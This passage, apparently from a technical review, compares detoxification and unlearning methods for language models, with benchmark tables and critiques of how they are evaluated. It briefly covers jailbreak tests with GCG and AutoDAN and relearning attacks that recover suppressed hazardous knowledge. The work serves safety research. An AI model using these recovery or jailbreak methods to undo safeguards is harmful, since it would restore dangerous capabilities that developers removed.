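| ProFS | 0.317 | 0.388 | 12.47 | 5.246 | 0.412 |
| GLOSS | 0.253 | 0.134 | 11.38 | 5.351 | 0.417 |
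| Random subspace | 0.462 | 0.589 | 13.83 | 4.821 | 0.356 |
| Gemma-2-9B, original | 0.424 | 0.459 | 15.76 | 5.401 | 0.364 |
| Safety tuning | 0.387 | 0.407 | 15.86 | 5.229 | 0.342 |
| DPO | 0.291 | 0.256 | 15.16 | 5.209 | 0.341 |
| ProFS | 0.231 | 0.268 | 18.76 | 4.219 | 0.311 |
| GLOSS | 0.228 | 0.215 | 17.37 | 4.938 | 0.358 |
| Random subspace | 0.414 | 0.456 | 17.57 | 4.846 | 0.321 |

On RealToxicityPrompts, GLOSS lowered toxicity by 44% on Qwen3-8B and 46% on Gemma-2-9B. It beat ProFS by a large margin on Qwen3-8B, but the two tied on Gemma on this test. On Qwen3-8B, GLOSS edited layers 6 to 28 while ProFS edited only layers 10 to 28, which may explain part of GLOSS's lead.

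Deleting a random subspace of the same size hardly changed toxicity, so GLOSS works because of the specific directions it removes. However, the random edit also raised Qwen3-8B's perplexity by 30%, which is puzzling because eight random directions out of 4,096 should account for only about 0.2% of a layer's output on average. A few extremely large activations could cause this, but the paper gives no explanation. The random edit is therefore a poor baseline for judging how little GLOSS disturbs the rest of the model.

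The ranking step also helps. Without it, Qwen3-8B's toxicity rose from 0.253 to 0.298 and its perplexity from 11.38 to 15.24. The differences were smaller on Qwen3-14B, where perplexity rose from 10.14 to 10.37.

Although the subspace is meant to be global, GLOSS does not edit every layer. On Qwen3-14B, projecting from the earliest layers onwards removed the most toxicity but severely increased perplexity. Starting between layers 8 and 16 kept most of the toxicity reduction and increased perplexity much less. On the smaller Qwen3 models, starting late left more toxicity.

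Duan and colleagues also tested the three Qwen3 models with GCG and AutoDAN, two automated methods for finding prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. The edited models produced much less toxic text than the originals under both attacks, and the 14-billion-parameter model did best. The paper does not specify whether the attacks targeted the edited models or reused prompts found on the originals. Reusing prompts would be a much easier test.

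### Does GLOSS preserve more of the model?

Duan and colleagues conclude that GLOSS preserves general ability better than other methods. Their comparison with ProFS supports this, since GLOSS has lower perplexity and better fluency and consistency on all six models. But ProFS removed ten directions per layer from most of the models, while GLOSS removed between five and eight from Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-J. Removing fewer directions should do less damage regardless of where they come from. A comparison with equal numbers of directions would separate the effect of how many directions are removed from the effect of where they come from.

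The claim does not hold against DPO, which has lower perplexity than GLOSS on all six models and better fluency on five. The consistency scores are split evenly, but the largest gap favours DPO: on Qwen3-14B, GLOSS lowered consistency from 0.486 to 0.378, while DPO lowered it to 0.432. However, GLOSS removed more toxicity than DPO on every model.

DPO also received only 2,000 training pairs here. With 24,576 pairs, Yang and colleagues lowered the toxicity of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.496 to 0.241, a reduction of 51%. In the GLOSS experiments, DPO reduced toxicity by 36% on the same model and GLOSS by 43%. The heavier DPO training also raised log perplexity from 1.94 to 2.69, roughly doubling perplexity, while GLOSS raised perplexity by 15%. The studies scored different lengths of text, but GLOSS may well harm Llama less than DPO at this level of detoxification.

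Self-Examination, which leaves the weights unchanged, did about as well as GLOSS on Qwen3-8B. It has the model check its own output, regenerate it up to three times if it is harmful, and refuse if it is still harmful after that. Its score on RealToxicityPrompts was 0.243, slightly below that of GLOSS, with no real change in perplexity. The check slows generation, and anyone who runs the model themselves can skip it.

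None of the main comparisons tests knowledge or reasoning. The nearest evidence is for ProFS, which *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated on seven such tests. With ProFS applied, Mistral 7B's average accuracy went from 69.6% to 70.1%, although its perplexity rose by 16%. Higher perplexity after an edit like this therefore need not mean lower accuracy on standard tests. GLOSS removes different directions, so its effect on these tests is still unknown.

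General tests could also miss the most likely damage. In Llama 3.1 8B, the second GLOSS direction promotes "male", "female" and words for sexual violence, and one of Gemma's directions promotes "biological". One sample prompt in the paper begins a news-style report in which a woman describes a man putting his hand somewhere. Five of the six original models, including Llama and GPT-J, continued it with a sexual assault. After GLOSS, Llama wrote that the man searched her bag, and GPT-J that he reached into her coat pocket for her phone. The classifier scores this as an improvement, but a model used to summarise court reports or support victims must be able to describe an assault.

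### Explicit words and implied abuse

GLOSS uses a list of bad words to select directions, so it is biased towards toxicity expressed in single words. One sample prompt stops partway through an insult telling someone to get their head out of their backside. The original Qwen3-14B supplied the rude word and scored 0.855 for toxicity. The edited model completed the same insult with "your posterior and get to work!" and scored 0.011.

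Abuse can also rely on stereotypes or insinuation, without using any word from such a list. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) points out that Detoxify learned mostly from explicit examples, so the classifier used to score GLOSS tends to miss the same implied abuse as GLOSS's word list. When the same study scored a small model, Pythia-1B, with a classifier trained on implied abuse, word filtering lowered the score only from 0.548 to 0.450, while the best method lowered it to 0.245. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes keyword methods as inadequate for implied hate.

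Duan and colleagues say that another signal, such as a classifier score, could replace the word list, but they did not try one. Singh and colleagues tried something close to this. They score a whole continuation for toxicity, remove one token at a time, and treat a token as toxic if removing it lowers the score enough. From these tokens they compute a toxic subspace for the model's last layer and project it out, at partial strength, while the model generates text. This lowered Mistral 7B's toxicity from 50.4% to 31.4% but barely changed GPT-2's. Adding it to ProFS lowered Mistral's toxicity from 34.8% to 29.7%, so ProFS had left some removable toxicity. They too measured toxicity with Detoxify, so the effect on implied abuse is still unknown.

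*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) found that edited models often seem less toxic because their text has degenerated. In one example, Qwen3-8B edited with GLOSS repeats "I'm not interested in your business" four times and gets a toxicity score of 0.012. The fluency figures suggest that such loops are not the main reason for GLOSS's results on Qwen3-8B, but they are harder to rule out on Gemma, where fluency drops from 5.401 to 4.938.

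### Constraining toxicity edits with ordinary text

GLOSS and ProFS are output-side projections, so neither limits its edit to input directions that ordinary text barely uses. *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does apply this constraint to toxicity, adapting AlphaEdit to repair toxic continuations one at a time.

AlphaEdit needs a new answer to insert, and a toxic continuation has no single correct replacement. FORGE finds one in four steps:

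1. The model continues a prompt, and a classifier scores the text after each token. The first score above 0.1 marks where toxicity begins.
2. The method deletes each of the last five tokens in turn. The token whose removal lowers the score most is the one to repair.
3. It tries the model's 30 most likely tokens at that position and picks the likeliest one that keeps the score at or below 0.1.
4. An AlphaEdit-style update makes this token more likely, using keys from a neutral corpus to compute the projector. The method keeps the update only if the toxicity of the full continuation does not rise by more than 0.02.

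The edits change feed-forward layers in the middle of the model. For comparison, a second version of FORGE has no null-space projector and instead edits the output matrix, which turns the final vector into token scores. This version searches for a small change that ranks the safe token above the toxic ones and keeps the same top-ranked token at protected positions.

Hsu and colleagues used about 40 prompts for the repairs and 1,886 others for testing, all of which mention gender or sex. Each cell below gives toxicity after the edit, then the increase in perplexity. LoRA here means fine-tuning the output matrix on the same prompts.

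| Model | Original toxicity | Null-space edit | Output-matrix edit | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.139 | 0.012 / 3.1% | 0.040 / 7.4% | 0.045 / 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.117 | 0.033 / 0.4% | 0.029 / 6.9% | 0.062 / 108.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.114 | 0.034 / 0.1% | 0.011 / 6.3% | 0.048 / 20.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.119 | 0.014 / 20.0% | 0.015 / 20.4% | 0.080 / 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.146 | 0.009 / 10.5% | 0.035 / 11.9% | 0.119 / 187.6% |

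The null-space edit lowered toxicity by 70% to 94% and had the smallest effect on perplexity for every model. Fine-tuning all the weights raised perplexity by at least 407%. Part of that increase came from training too long. When Hsu and colleagues stopped training GPT-2 early, perplexity rose by only 23%, which is still far more than with the null-space edit. Fine-tuning had only a few dozen examples to train on, which is very little, so these results do not show how it would compare with the edit given a normal amount of data.

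The results also don't show that the projector protected the models. Hsu and colleagues did not run the null-space edit without it, and AlphaEdit's projector was close to the identity matrix at its usual threshold. On the two Llama models, the output-matrix edit raised perplexity by almost the same amount as the null-space edit. The Qwen results are more consistent with a protective effect, since perplexity hardly changed even though the edit changed the feed-forward weights by 7% to 10%.

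Another explanation for the Qwen result is that the edit missed the layers that most affect toxicity. Hsu and colleagues switched off feed-forward layers one at a time and found that toxicity in Qwen2.5-3B depended most on layers more than 90% of the way through the model. The null-space edit stopped at 67%. In Llama 3.2 1B, the most important layer was at the edge of the edited range, and the edit removed more toxicity.

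The prompts were also easier than those in the GLOSS study. The unedited models scored between 0.11 and 0.15, compared with more than 0.4 in the GLOSS tests. The prompts come from HolisticBias, which inserts descriptions of people into sentence templates, so the prompts' keys are probably similar. That similarity would help a few dozen edits carry over to nearly 1,900 test prompts, but edits may not carry over in the same way for abuse that can follow almost any text. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was the only test of what the models retained.

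AlphaEdit had almost no effect in a related experiment on refusals. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used it to try to make Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse harmful requests, with a projector computed from harmless instructions. The refusal rate under attack went from 49.9% to 50.3%. They conclude that null-space constraints are too restrictive for changing behaviour, but they edited a single feed-forward layer and did not test the same edit without the projector. FORGE edits several layers and aims at a specific next word, and either difference could help explain its larger effect.

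No published study appears to have added an input-side constraint to GLOSS or ProFS. The algebra for it would be simple. With P for the projector onto directions that ordinary text barely uses, the edit becomes

W' = W − P_toxic W P.

For an ordinary key k, Pk is close to zero, so the edit hardly changes the output, even if the output has a component in the toxic subspace. But a toxic sentence also consists largely of ordinary words and grammar. If its keys lie mostly outside the near-null subspace, the edit would leave most of the toxic output in place, and a looser threshold would bring back the side effects that the constraint was meant to prevent.

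## Whether the knowledge is removed or suppressed

An edit suppresses knowledge if the model no longer shows it under ordinary questioning but the weights still hold it. It removes the knowledge if getting it back is as hard as teaching it to a model that never had it. Suppression may be enough for a company that keeps the weights private and only answers queries. Once the weights are public, anyone can retrain them, so hazardous knowledge has to be removed. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* similarly rates a change in behaviour as sufficient against verbatim copying of protected text, but calls for true forgetting of hazardous knowledge, which it defines as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. None of the methods it covers reliably achieves true forgetting.

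### What the edited weights still contain

The formulas for the edits allow some deductions about what survives, though these are reasoning and not experimental results.

Write an input-side edit as W' = W + EP, where P is the projector onto directions that retained text barely uses. Split the hazardous key k_f into the part it shares with retained text, s = (I − P)k_f, and the rest, n = Pk_f. Since P deletes s,

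W's = Ws,  W'k_f = Ws + (W + E)n.

The constraint that protects ordinary text therefore also preserves the old mapping on s. An edit can't delete Ws, only cancel it by adding an opposite vector through n. In the earlier worked example with k_f = (0.995, 0, 0.1), the edited matrix returns zero for the full key. Setting the small third component to zero makes the matrix again return nearly all of the original value, unless W stretches the third axis strongly.

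How much this matters depends on what s contains. At AlphaEdit's usual threshold, only a few dozen directions count as shared, which is probably too few to hold much detail about individual facts. A stricter threshold protects ordinary text better but leaves more of the old mapping in place. Hazardous virology overlaps with harmless virology, so s could contain much of the information that identifies a hazardous answer.

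UUE's edit is easier to undo, because its adapter is detachable. A developer could multiply the adapter U' into W before releasing the model, but an invertible linear map destroys no information: U'⁻¹(U'W) = W. For a single token with key k and answer-strengthening addition δ, the adapter is

U' = I − (2k + δ)(Pk)ᵀ / (‖Pk‖² + λ),

which fails to be invertible only if ‖Pk‖² + Pk·δ happens to equal λ. In practice, a nearly singular adapter could still lose detail to rounding, and Wang and colleagues don't report how close theirs comes to that.

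Once merged, NSRU's update adds a matrix of rank at most 64 to each attention matrix, so another update of the same rank could reverse it.

The output-side projection, W' = (I − Q)W, does remove information from the edited layer. Two outputs that differ only in the deleted directions become identical, so nobody can compute W from W'. But attention and the unedited feed-forward layers may still supply the missing component, as noted for ZeroUnlearn. ProFS and GLOSS edit many more layers, but they delete at most 14 directions from each, so someone retraining the model would have to rebuild only a small part of each matrix. None of these projections changes the earlier matrix that produces the keys, which identify the input.

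### Low scores with unchanged weights

Benchmark scores cannot show whether any of this surviving information matters. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) describes GUARD-IT, a method that never changes the model's weights. It groups the forget texts by topic and records the model's average activation for each group at one early layer. For each question, a small separate encoder compares the question with the groups. If none is similar enough, the model answers as usual.

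If a group matches, GUARD-IT takes its average activation, removes the component along the average for ordinary text and rescales the result to a typical length. Call this vector v. The model's own activation h then becomes

h' = (h − αv) · ‖h‖ / ‖h − αv‖,

which turns h away from the forbidden topic without changing its length. The constant α controls how far it turns.

On Zephyr-7B, this method lowered WMDP cybersecurity accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5% and MMLU from 58.9 to 58.1. KUDA and NSRU, which change the model's weights, reached 26.8% and 27.7% on the same WMDP test. Yet Turani and colleagues say that the forgotten content stays in the parameters and that removing the stored vectors restores the original model, so a WMDP score near chance can occur even when no knowledge has been removed.

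Several tests that seem more demanding have the same weakness. On TOFU's task of forgetting 1% of its invented authors, GUARD-IT reached a forget quality of 0.77 on a 1-billion-parameter Llama and 0.92 on a 3-billion-parameter one. Both scores are above 0.05, the usual threshold for being indistinguishable from a model that never saw those authors. When Turani and colleagues replaced the rotation with an instruction to refuse, forget quality on the smaller model fell to 0.003. The test can therefore distinguish a refusal from a deeper change in the model's probabilities, but it cannot show whether that deeper change removed the knowledge.

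Membership inference, which estimates whether a text was in the training data, is no more decisive. Wang and colleagues used it to check UUE on Phi-1.5, with a score that rises as the forgotten texts look less like training data. The score rose from 0.44 to 0.64, the highest of the methods they compared, though they treat it only as supplementary evidence. GUARD-IT made four of five such attacks fail, again without removing anything. However, the forgotten texts then looked even less like training data than texts the model was not trained on, so an attacker who knew about the defence could reverse the decision rule and still tell the two apart fairly well.

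Passing a quantization test, as KUDA did, does not show that the knowledge was removed. GUARD-IT keeps working on 4-bit models because it computes its vectors from the quantized model. If an edit to the weights survives quantization, the change was too large for rounding to erase, but an adapter or a large offset can survive it too.

There is also some doubt about what score WMDP should show after successful removal. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* contains a manual check of 128 cybersecurity questions, of which the raters considered 20 harmless. One asks which command changes a file's permissions. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), the unedited model scored 58% on the whole test. If it kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed on the rest, it would score

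(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 ≈ 30%.

Removing only the hazardous knowledge would leave a model's cybersecurity accuracy somewhat above the 25% expected from guessing, because the model could still answer some harmless questions. Zephyr, which starts near 44%, would score 28% if it kept its original accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the rest. A model that knew all 20 harmless answers would score 37%.

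Multiple-choice questions also measure only recognition. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, tried directly lowering the score of the hazardous answer's words. The model stopped producing the answer but could still pick it out of four options. With NPO, as described earlier, a model picked the wrong option because its language had broken down. A useful evaluation needs both multiple-choice questions and free-form generation, followed by an attempt to recover the knowledge.

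### What comes back

One approach is to look for the answer inside the model. *Mechanistic Unlearning* reports that in 2023 Patil and colleagues found correct answers to edited facts in the vectors passed between a model's layers. Finding the answer there is good evidence of suppression, but failing to find it is only weak evidence of removal. In *Beyond Forgetting*, reading out every layer of one group of unlearned models did not reveal the forgotten knowledge, even though retraining could still restore it.

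Retraining gives stronger evidence if the model is retrained and tested on different facts. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger divided the forget set into two parts that reveal as little as possible about each other. They unlearned both, retrained the model on one part and tested it on the other. Correct answers suggest that the weights still held the information, because the retraining data did not contain it. Citing this work, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* that recovery rates exceeded 88% for leading methods. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues also found that unlearning methods for hazardous knowledge were easy to reverse.

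More recent results for fine-tuning methods are similar. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), Zephyr-7B scored 26% on WMDP biology after NPO. Brief retraining raised this to 51%, and training on a sample of 60 texts raised it to 63%, about the score of the unedited model in other studies. The texts came from the forget set, so the model may have learned some answers from them, but it is unlikely to have relearned the whole subject from only 60.

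*Beyond Forgetting* found that retraining models on forgotten biology also restored their knowledge of cybersecurity, and that retraining on cybersecurity also restored biology. Retraining on unrelated text did not have this effect. This result is harder to explain as new learning, because biology papers don't teach anyone to find software vulnerabilities. The unlearning must have suppressed both subjects through a shared change that retraining on either one could undo.

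Low recovery can be misleading too, so a relearning score means little without a check that the unlearned model still works. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) covers 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. RMU regained 27 percentage points on average across biology and cybersecurity, and an adaptive version of RMU regained 30. The versions that regained little after substantial changes were mostly those whose general behaviour had already collapsed.

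Some of the accuracy a model recovers through retraining may not reflect recovered knowledge. Sondej and Yang found that, among cybersecurity questions on which retraining raised a model's score, the correct answer was the longest of the four options 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the other questions they examined. Retraining may have taught the model what correct answers tend to look like. They had only 28 questions for this comparison, so it is more useful as a warning about the test than as an estimate of how much guessing contributes.

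### Does avoiding shared directions make forgetting last?

The studies of KUDA, UUE and ZeroUnlearn included no relearning test. The closest evidence comes from Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, which keeps each training step away from directions that many texts share.

For a feed-forward matrix, one example contributes an update proportional to gkᵀ, where k is the incoming activation and g the gradient arriving at the matrix's output. CIR removes common directions from both vectors:

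update ∝ (I − C_g) gkᵀ (I − C_k).

C_k projects onto the 24 most common activation directions, starting with the mean, and C_g does the same for 36 gradient directions. The factor on the right is an input-side constraint much like KUDA's. The main difference is that Sondej and Yang compute the common directions from the forget texts instead of from a retain set, because this worked best. They also recompute them after every pass through the data.

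One proposed explanation for the fragility of ordinary unlearning is that much of the apparent forgetting is damage to something general, such as the idea of a capital city. A training step that makes "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" also weakens "Madrid" after "The capital of Spain is", 84% as strongly. An attacker's training data contains other capitals, so retraining on it repairs the general idea and restores "Paris" too.

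In 50 unlearning runs, retraining did not reverse the forgetting that occurred before the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%, but it could usually reverse later forgetting. Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% cut-off by trial and error, so it is not a general constant, but the pattern supports their explanation.

Xiao and colleagues ran a larger comparison on Llama 3.1 8B. The basic method in the table, output breaking, trains the model so that its feed-forward outputs on hazardous text are at right angles to the original ones. CIR also projects the updates. MCU, which they introduced, instead removes the dominant directions of the forget texts from the vectors in the loss. "Relearned" is the accuracy on held-out questions after retraining on the other facts.

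| Method | Cyber: unlearned | Cyber: relearned | Biology: unlearned | Biology: relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| Output breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| Output breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| Output breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| Output breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

When output breaking was used alone, retraining almost completely reversed it, bringing scores back near the original model's 57.6 on cybersecurity and 64.0 on biology. The perpendicular outputs that ZeroUnlearn enforces are therefore weak evidence that its forgetting would last.

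CIR accounted for most of the resistance to retraining. MCU added little by itself but helped when combined with CIR. With both, the MMLU score stayed within a point of the original 65.1, so a general loss of capability does not explain the resistance. CIR's scores before retraining were low, some of them below chance, which exaggerates how much accuracy returned. The scores after retraining are therefore the better comparison.

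Xiao and colleagues also offer a theory of why dominant directions recover first. In a simplified linear model of training, the fraction of a change that retraining reverses along direction i is approximately

1 − exp(−cσ_i²T),

where σ_i² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T the number of retraining steps and c a constant. If retraining reverses 95% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Their measurements show the same ordering, with recovery often above 90% in the dominant directions.

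These results favour the basic idea of null-space editing. CIR barely changes the old mapping on common directions, yet the tested facts mostly stayed forgotten, so what survives in Ws is not necessarily enough to rebuild a specific fact.

They do not test the methods in the preceding sections, though. CIR excludes a few dozen common directions, trains on short sentences that each state one hazardous fact, and stops as soon as general performance slips. KUDA lost 1 to 4 MMLU points, and UUE lost 12 on Zephyr-7B. MMLU and the loss on ordinary text are different measures, but drops of that size suggest that part of the forgetting was reversible.

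KUDA's loss has another weakness, which Sondej and Yang identified in Circuit Breakers, an older method that also lowers the cosine between the old and new activations. Adding a large perpendicular vector to the original activation lowers the cosine without removing the original. The cosine falls from 1 to 0.32 if the added vector is three times as long as the original, and to 0.10 if it is ten times as long. Sondej and Yang saw activations grow under losses of this type and switched to the dot product, which doesn't change when a perpendicular vector is added. It is unknown whether KUDA's activations also grow.

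The output shifts an edit produces may matter as much as the input directions it acts on. Suppose two hazardous questions have keys k₁ and k₂ of length 1 with a dot product of 0.9, and an edit shifts both outputs by the same vector c. Someone who retrains the model on the first question can undo the shift with the weight change −ck₁ᵀ. This also moves the second question's output by −0.9c, which removes nine tenths of its suppression without any training on that question. If the edit had used perpendicular shifts c₁ and c₂, undoing c₁ would leave c₂ in place. The null-space constraint doesn't prevent retraining from undoing the suppression, because it restricts only the original edit.

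This linear picture fits the recovery across subjects, since RMU-type methods push the activations for all hazardous text towards one vector. It also suggests that AlphaEdit's shifts towards a common refusal would be easier to reverse than UUE's, which depend on each original answer. But *Unlearning That Lasts* reports a counterexample, a fine-tuning method that trains the model on one fixed reply. After being retrained on two of five forgotten topics, the model answered only 9 of 60 questions about the other three. The method has no null-space constraint, so durable forgetting does not require one either.

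The choice of layers may also matter. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues compared ways of choosing which components to train, using facts about athletes and general facts from CounterFact. For the athletes, they trained probes to predict a person's sport from the model's activations, then selected the feed-forward layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They took these layers to be the lookup stage. They then retrained the edited models on half of the changed facts and tested them on the other half.

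In Guo and colleagues' experiments, models edited at the lookup stage relearned the old answers more slowly or not at all. Editing the components found by causal tracing was often no better than training the whole model. This strengthens the earlier concern about AlphaEdit and KUDA, which both choose their layers by causal tracing. However, Guo and colleagues made their edits with ordinary fine-tuning, and nobody has repeated the comparison with a null-space edit.

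### A model that never saw the hazardous text

Relearning scores need a baseline, because a model can also improve during retraining by learning new facts or guessing better. The natural baseline is a model trained on data with the hazardous text filtered out. Researchers could retrain the filtered model and the edited one on the same material and compare how quickly they improve on held-out questions. If the edited model improves faster, its weights still held information that helped it relearn. If the two improve at the same rate, the edit meets the definition of removal, at least for those questions.

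TOFU's reference model is one of the two models needed for this comparison. Wang and colleagues used it to judge UUE's answers, but they did not retrain both models to see which relearned faster. For WMDP, the same comparison would need a second full training run on a filtered corpus. Without that comparison, there is no way to tell whether the 5.7 points of cybersecurity accuracy regained under CIR and MCU came from surviving knowledge or from better guessing.

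Filtering has advantages as a method as well as a baseline. A filtered model has no old mapping under an added offset, no adapter to detach and no unedited layer that still stores the targeted fact. But filtering requires classifying each document accurately, and a filter strict enough to catch the hazardous details also discards harmless biology. Sondej and Yang note that even the existing collections of hazardous texts for unlearning consist mostly of harmless material. A filtered model may also infer some hazardous facts from the ordinary science in its training data. It is still a fair baseline, since an edit can hardly be expected to leave a model with less hazardous knowledge than one that was never trained on the dangerous text.

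However, filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help with a model that already exists. Neither filtering nor removal stops a user from putting the missing information into the prompt.

### Toxicity as a different target

Toxic language may need a different method and standard of success than hazardous knowledge. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, first tried one objective for both, a version of RMU that compares directions instead of distances. Applied to toxic text, it reduced toxicity by only 2–3%.

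They then trained a probe at several layers to separate toxic from harmless text. If t_i is the probe's direction at layer i and h_i the model's vector at the last token of a toxic text, their new loss is

L_forget = E_toxic [ Σ_i (h_i·t_i)² ].

It is zero when the vectors have no component along any of the toxic directions. With nine layers spread from early to late, this reduced toxicity by 6–24% across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

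The probes also showed that the toxic direction changes with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between two layers' directions was mostly below 0.5, although the late layers were more alike. This favours ProFS, which uses a separate subspace for each layer, over the single subspace in GLOSS. It doesn't refute GLOSS, because the probes measure the running vector that all earlier layers have contributed to, while GLOSS finds directions in what each layer adds to that vector.

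Atil and colleagues conclude that models represent dangerous knowledge and toxicity differently. Earlier research supports this, tracing factual recall to particular token positions and layers, whereas toxicity appears spread across many layers. Their own comparison is less conclusive because the new loss differs from the old one both in the number of layers and in using a measured toxic direction, and they did not try a multi-layer version on dangerous knowledge. The benefit was also uneven. On a 0-to-1 score combining forgetting and general ability, Llama improved from 0.34 to 0.43, but the other three models gained only 0.02 or 0.03.

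Sondej and Yang give a separate reason to treat tendencies differently from facts. CIR treats directions common to many texts as irrelevant to what the model should forget. This works for a rare fact about a pathogen, but a tendency such as deceptiveness may depend on directions that appear throughout ordinary text. An input-side constraint on toxicity would have the same problem, as described for GLOSS.

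Removal may be the wrong goal for toxicity. A model has to recognise abuse to moderate a forum, translate a threatening letter or explain why a word is offensive. Deleting everything it knows about abusive language would make it worse at these tasks. Users want a model that understands insults but doesn't produce them unprompted, which means suppressing toxic output while keeping the knowledge behind it.

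The relearning standard is also of little use for toxicity. Knowledge of a weapon may be hard to acquire, so having to reteach it to a model is a real obstacle for an attacker. Abusive language is easy to find and probably easy to teach to any fluent model, including one whose developers filtered it out of the training data, so even complete removal would offer little protection against someone who wants a toxic model.

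The more relevant risk is that toxicity returns by accident. Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning. A company that fine-tunes a detoxified model to answer customers' questions would need to know whether the edit survives that training, even if the model could still relearn the original toxic directions.

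## Side effects compared with fine-tuning-based unlearning

Null-space edits are worth their extra complexity only if they damage a model less than ordinary fine-tuning does. Testing this takes some care. A method that forgets less usually damages less too, so two models need to reach the same level of forgetting before anyone compares what they have kept. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, describe a technique that can help here, which mixes the weights from before and after unlearning:

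αθ_unlearned + (1 − α)θ_original.

Lowering α restores general ability but also brings back some of the unlearned material. Researchers can adjust α until two models do equally well on retained questions, then compare how much each has unlearned.

Both methods should also use the same retain data and receive the same amount of tuning. Tests should cover harmless subjects close to the hazardous ones, where damage is most likely. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions.

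### RMU's damage to virology and computer security

Most null-space papers on hazardous knowledge try to improve on RMU, a fine-tuning method. Li and colleagues introduced RMU in the WMDP paper and reported results for four neighbouring MMLU subjects separately.

| Model | Version | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU, all | College biology | Virology | College computer science | Computer security |
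|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 68.1 | 52.4 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 63.2 | 25.9 | 49.0 | 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | Original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 88.9 | 57.2 | 63.0 | 84.0 |
| Yi-34B | RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 84.0 | 22.3 | 57.0 | 46.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Original | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 82.6 | 50.0 | 64.0 | 80.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 81.3 | 34.3 | 67.0 | 58.0 |

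The overall MMLU score fell by only one or two points, but virology scores fell to about the level of guessing on Zephyr and Yi, and computer security scores fell by 20 to 38 points. These losses barely affect the overall score because it averages 57 subjects. If every subject counts equally, Zephyr's combined loss of 46.5 points in the two subjects lowers the average by just 0.8 points.

Li and colleagues attribute the damage to their general Wikipedia retain set, which did not enable RMU to separate hazardous virology from ordinary virology. More distant subjects were largely unaffected. Zephyr's score on the WMDP chemistry questions, which RMU did not target, stayed at 45.8. When the team used RMU to remove physics knowledge instead, mathematics scores changed little.

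RMU was originally compared with three weak methods, two of which, SCRUB and SSD, came from image classification. The team tried at least 18 settings for each method, but none got Zephyr's biology score below 43, and all lowered its MMLU score by more than six points.

Newer fine-tuning methods have not always done better than RMU. In the KUDA paper, Fang and colleagues also tested NPO and its variant SimNPO on Zephyr. NPO scored 42.9 on hazardous biology, 36.3 on cybersecurity and 45.7 on MMLU, and SimNPO scored 39.6, 33.8 and 48.3. Both removed less hazardous knowledge than RMU and lowered MMLU more. The more promising successors are hybrids such as CIR, which fine-tunes the model but removes common directions from each update.

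### One baseline, two very different results

Later papers disagree about how well RMU itself works. The table shows three reports of its effect on the same model, Zephyr-7B.

| Source | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (WMDP) | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Fang and colleagues (KUDA) | 63.8 → 29.2 | 43.8 → 27.9 | 58.1 → 56.9 |
| Wang and colleagues (UUE) | 64.5 → 40.9 | 44.5 → 30.4 | 60.8 → 42.4 |

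The choice of subjects may explain most of the gap in MMLU, because the UUE paper's average is mainly over topics close to the hazards. In the WMDP paper, the average for the four neighbouring subjects falls 13.1 points after RMU, from 58.9 to 45.8. The UUE paper reports a fall of 18.4 points.

The gap in hazardous biology is harder to explain. The biology test has 1,273 questions, so a difference of almost 12 points is far too large to be chance. Both teams say they took settings for competing methods from earlier work where they could. The KUDA team's result is more credible because it is close to the original RMU result. The UUE team probably set up or trained RMU differently.

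UUE's apparent advantage depends on which RMU result it is compared with. On Zephyr, UUE scored 37.0 on biology, 33.8 on cybersecurity and 48.7 on MMLU. Compared with the RMU run in the same paper, it removed about as much hazardous knowledge on average and kept six more points on MMLU. Compared with the original RMU result, it removed less in both subjects, by almost six points each. If the UUE paper's MMLU average covers the same four neighbouring subjects, UUE also did about as much damage there as the original RMU, with a loss of 12.1 points compared with 13.1.

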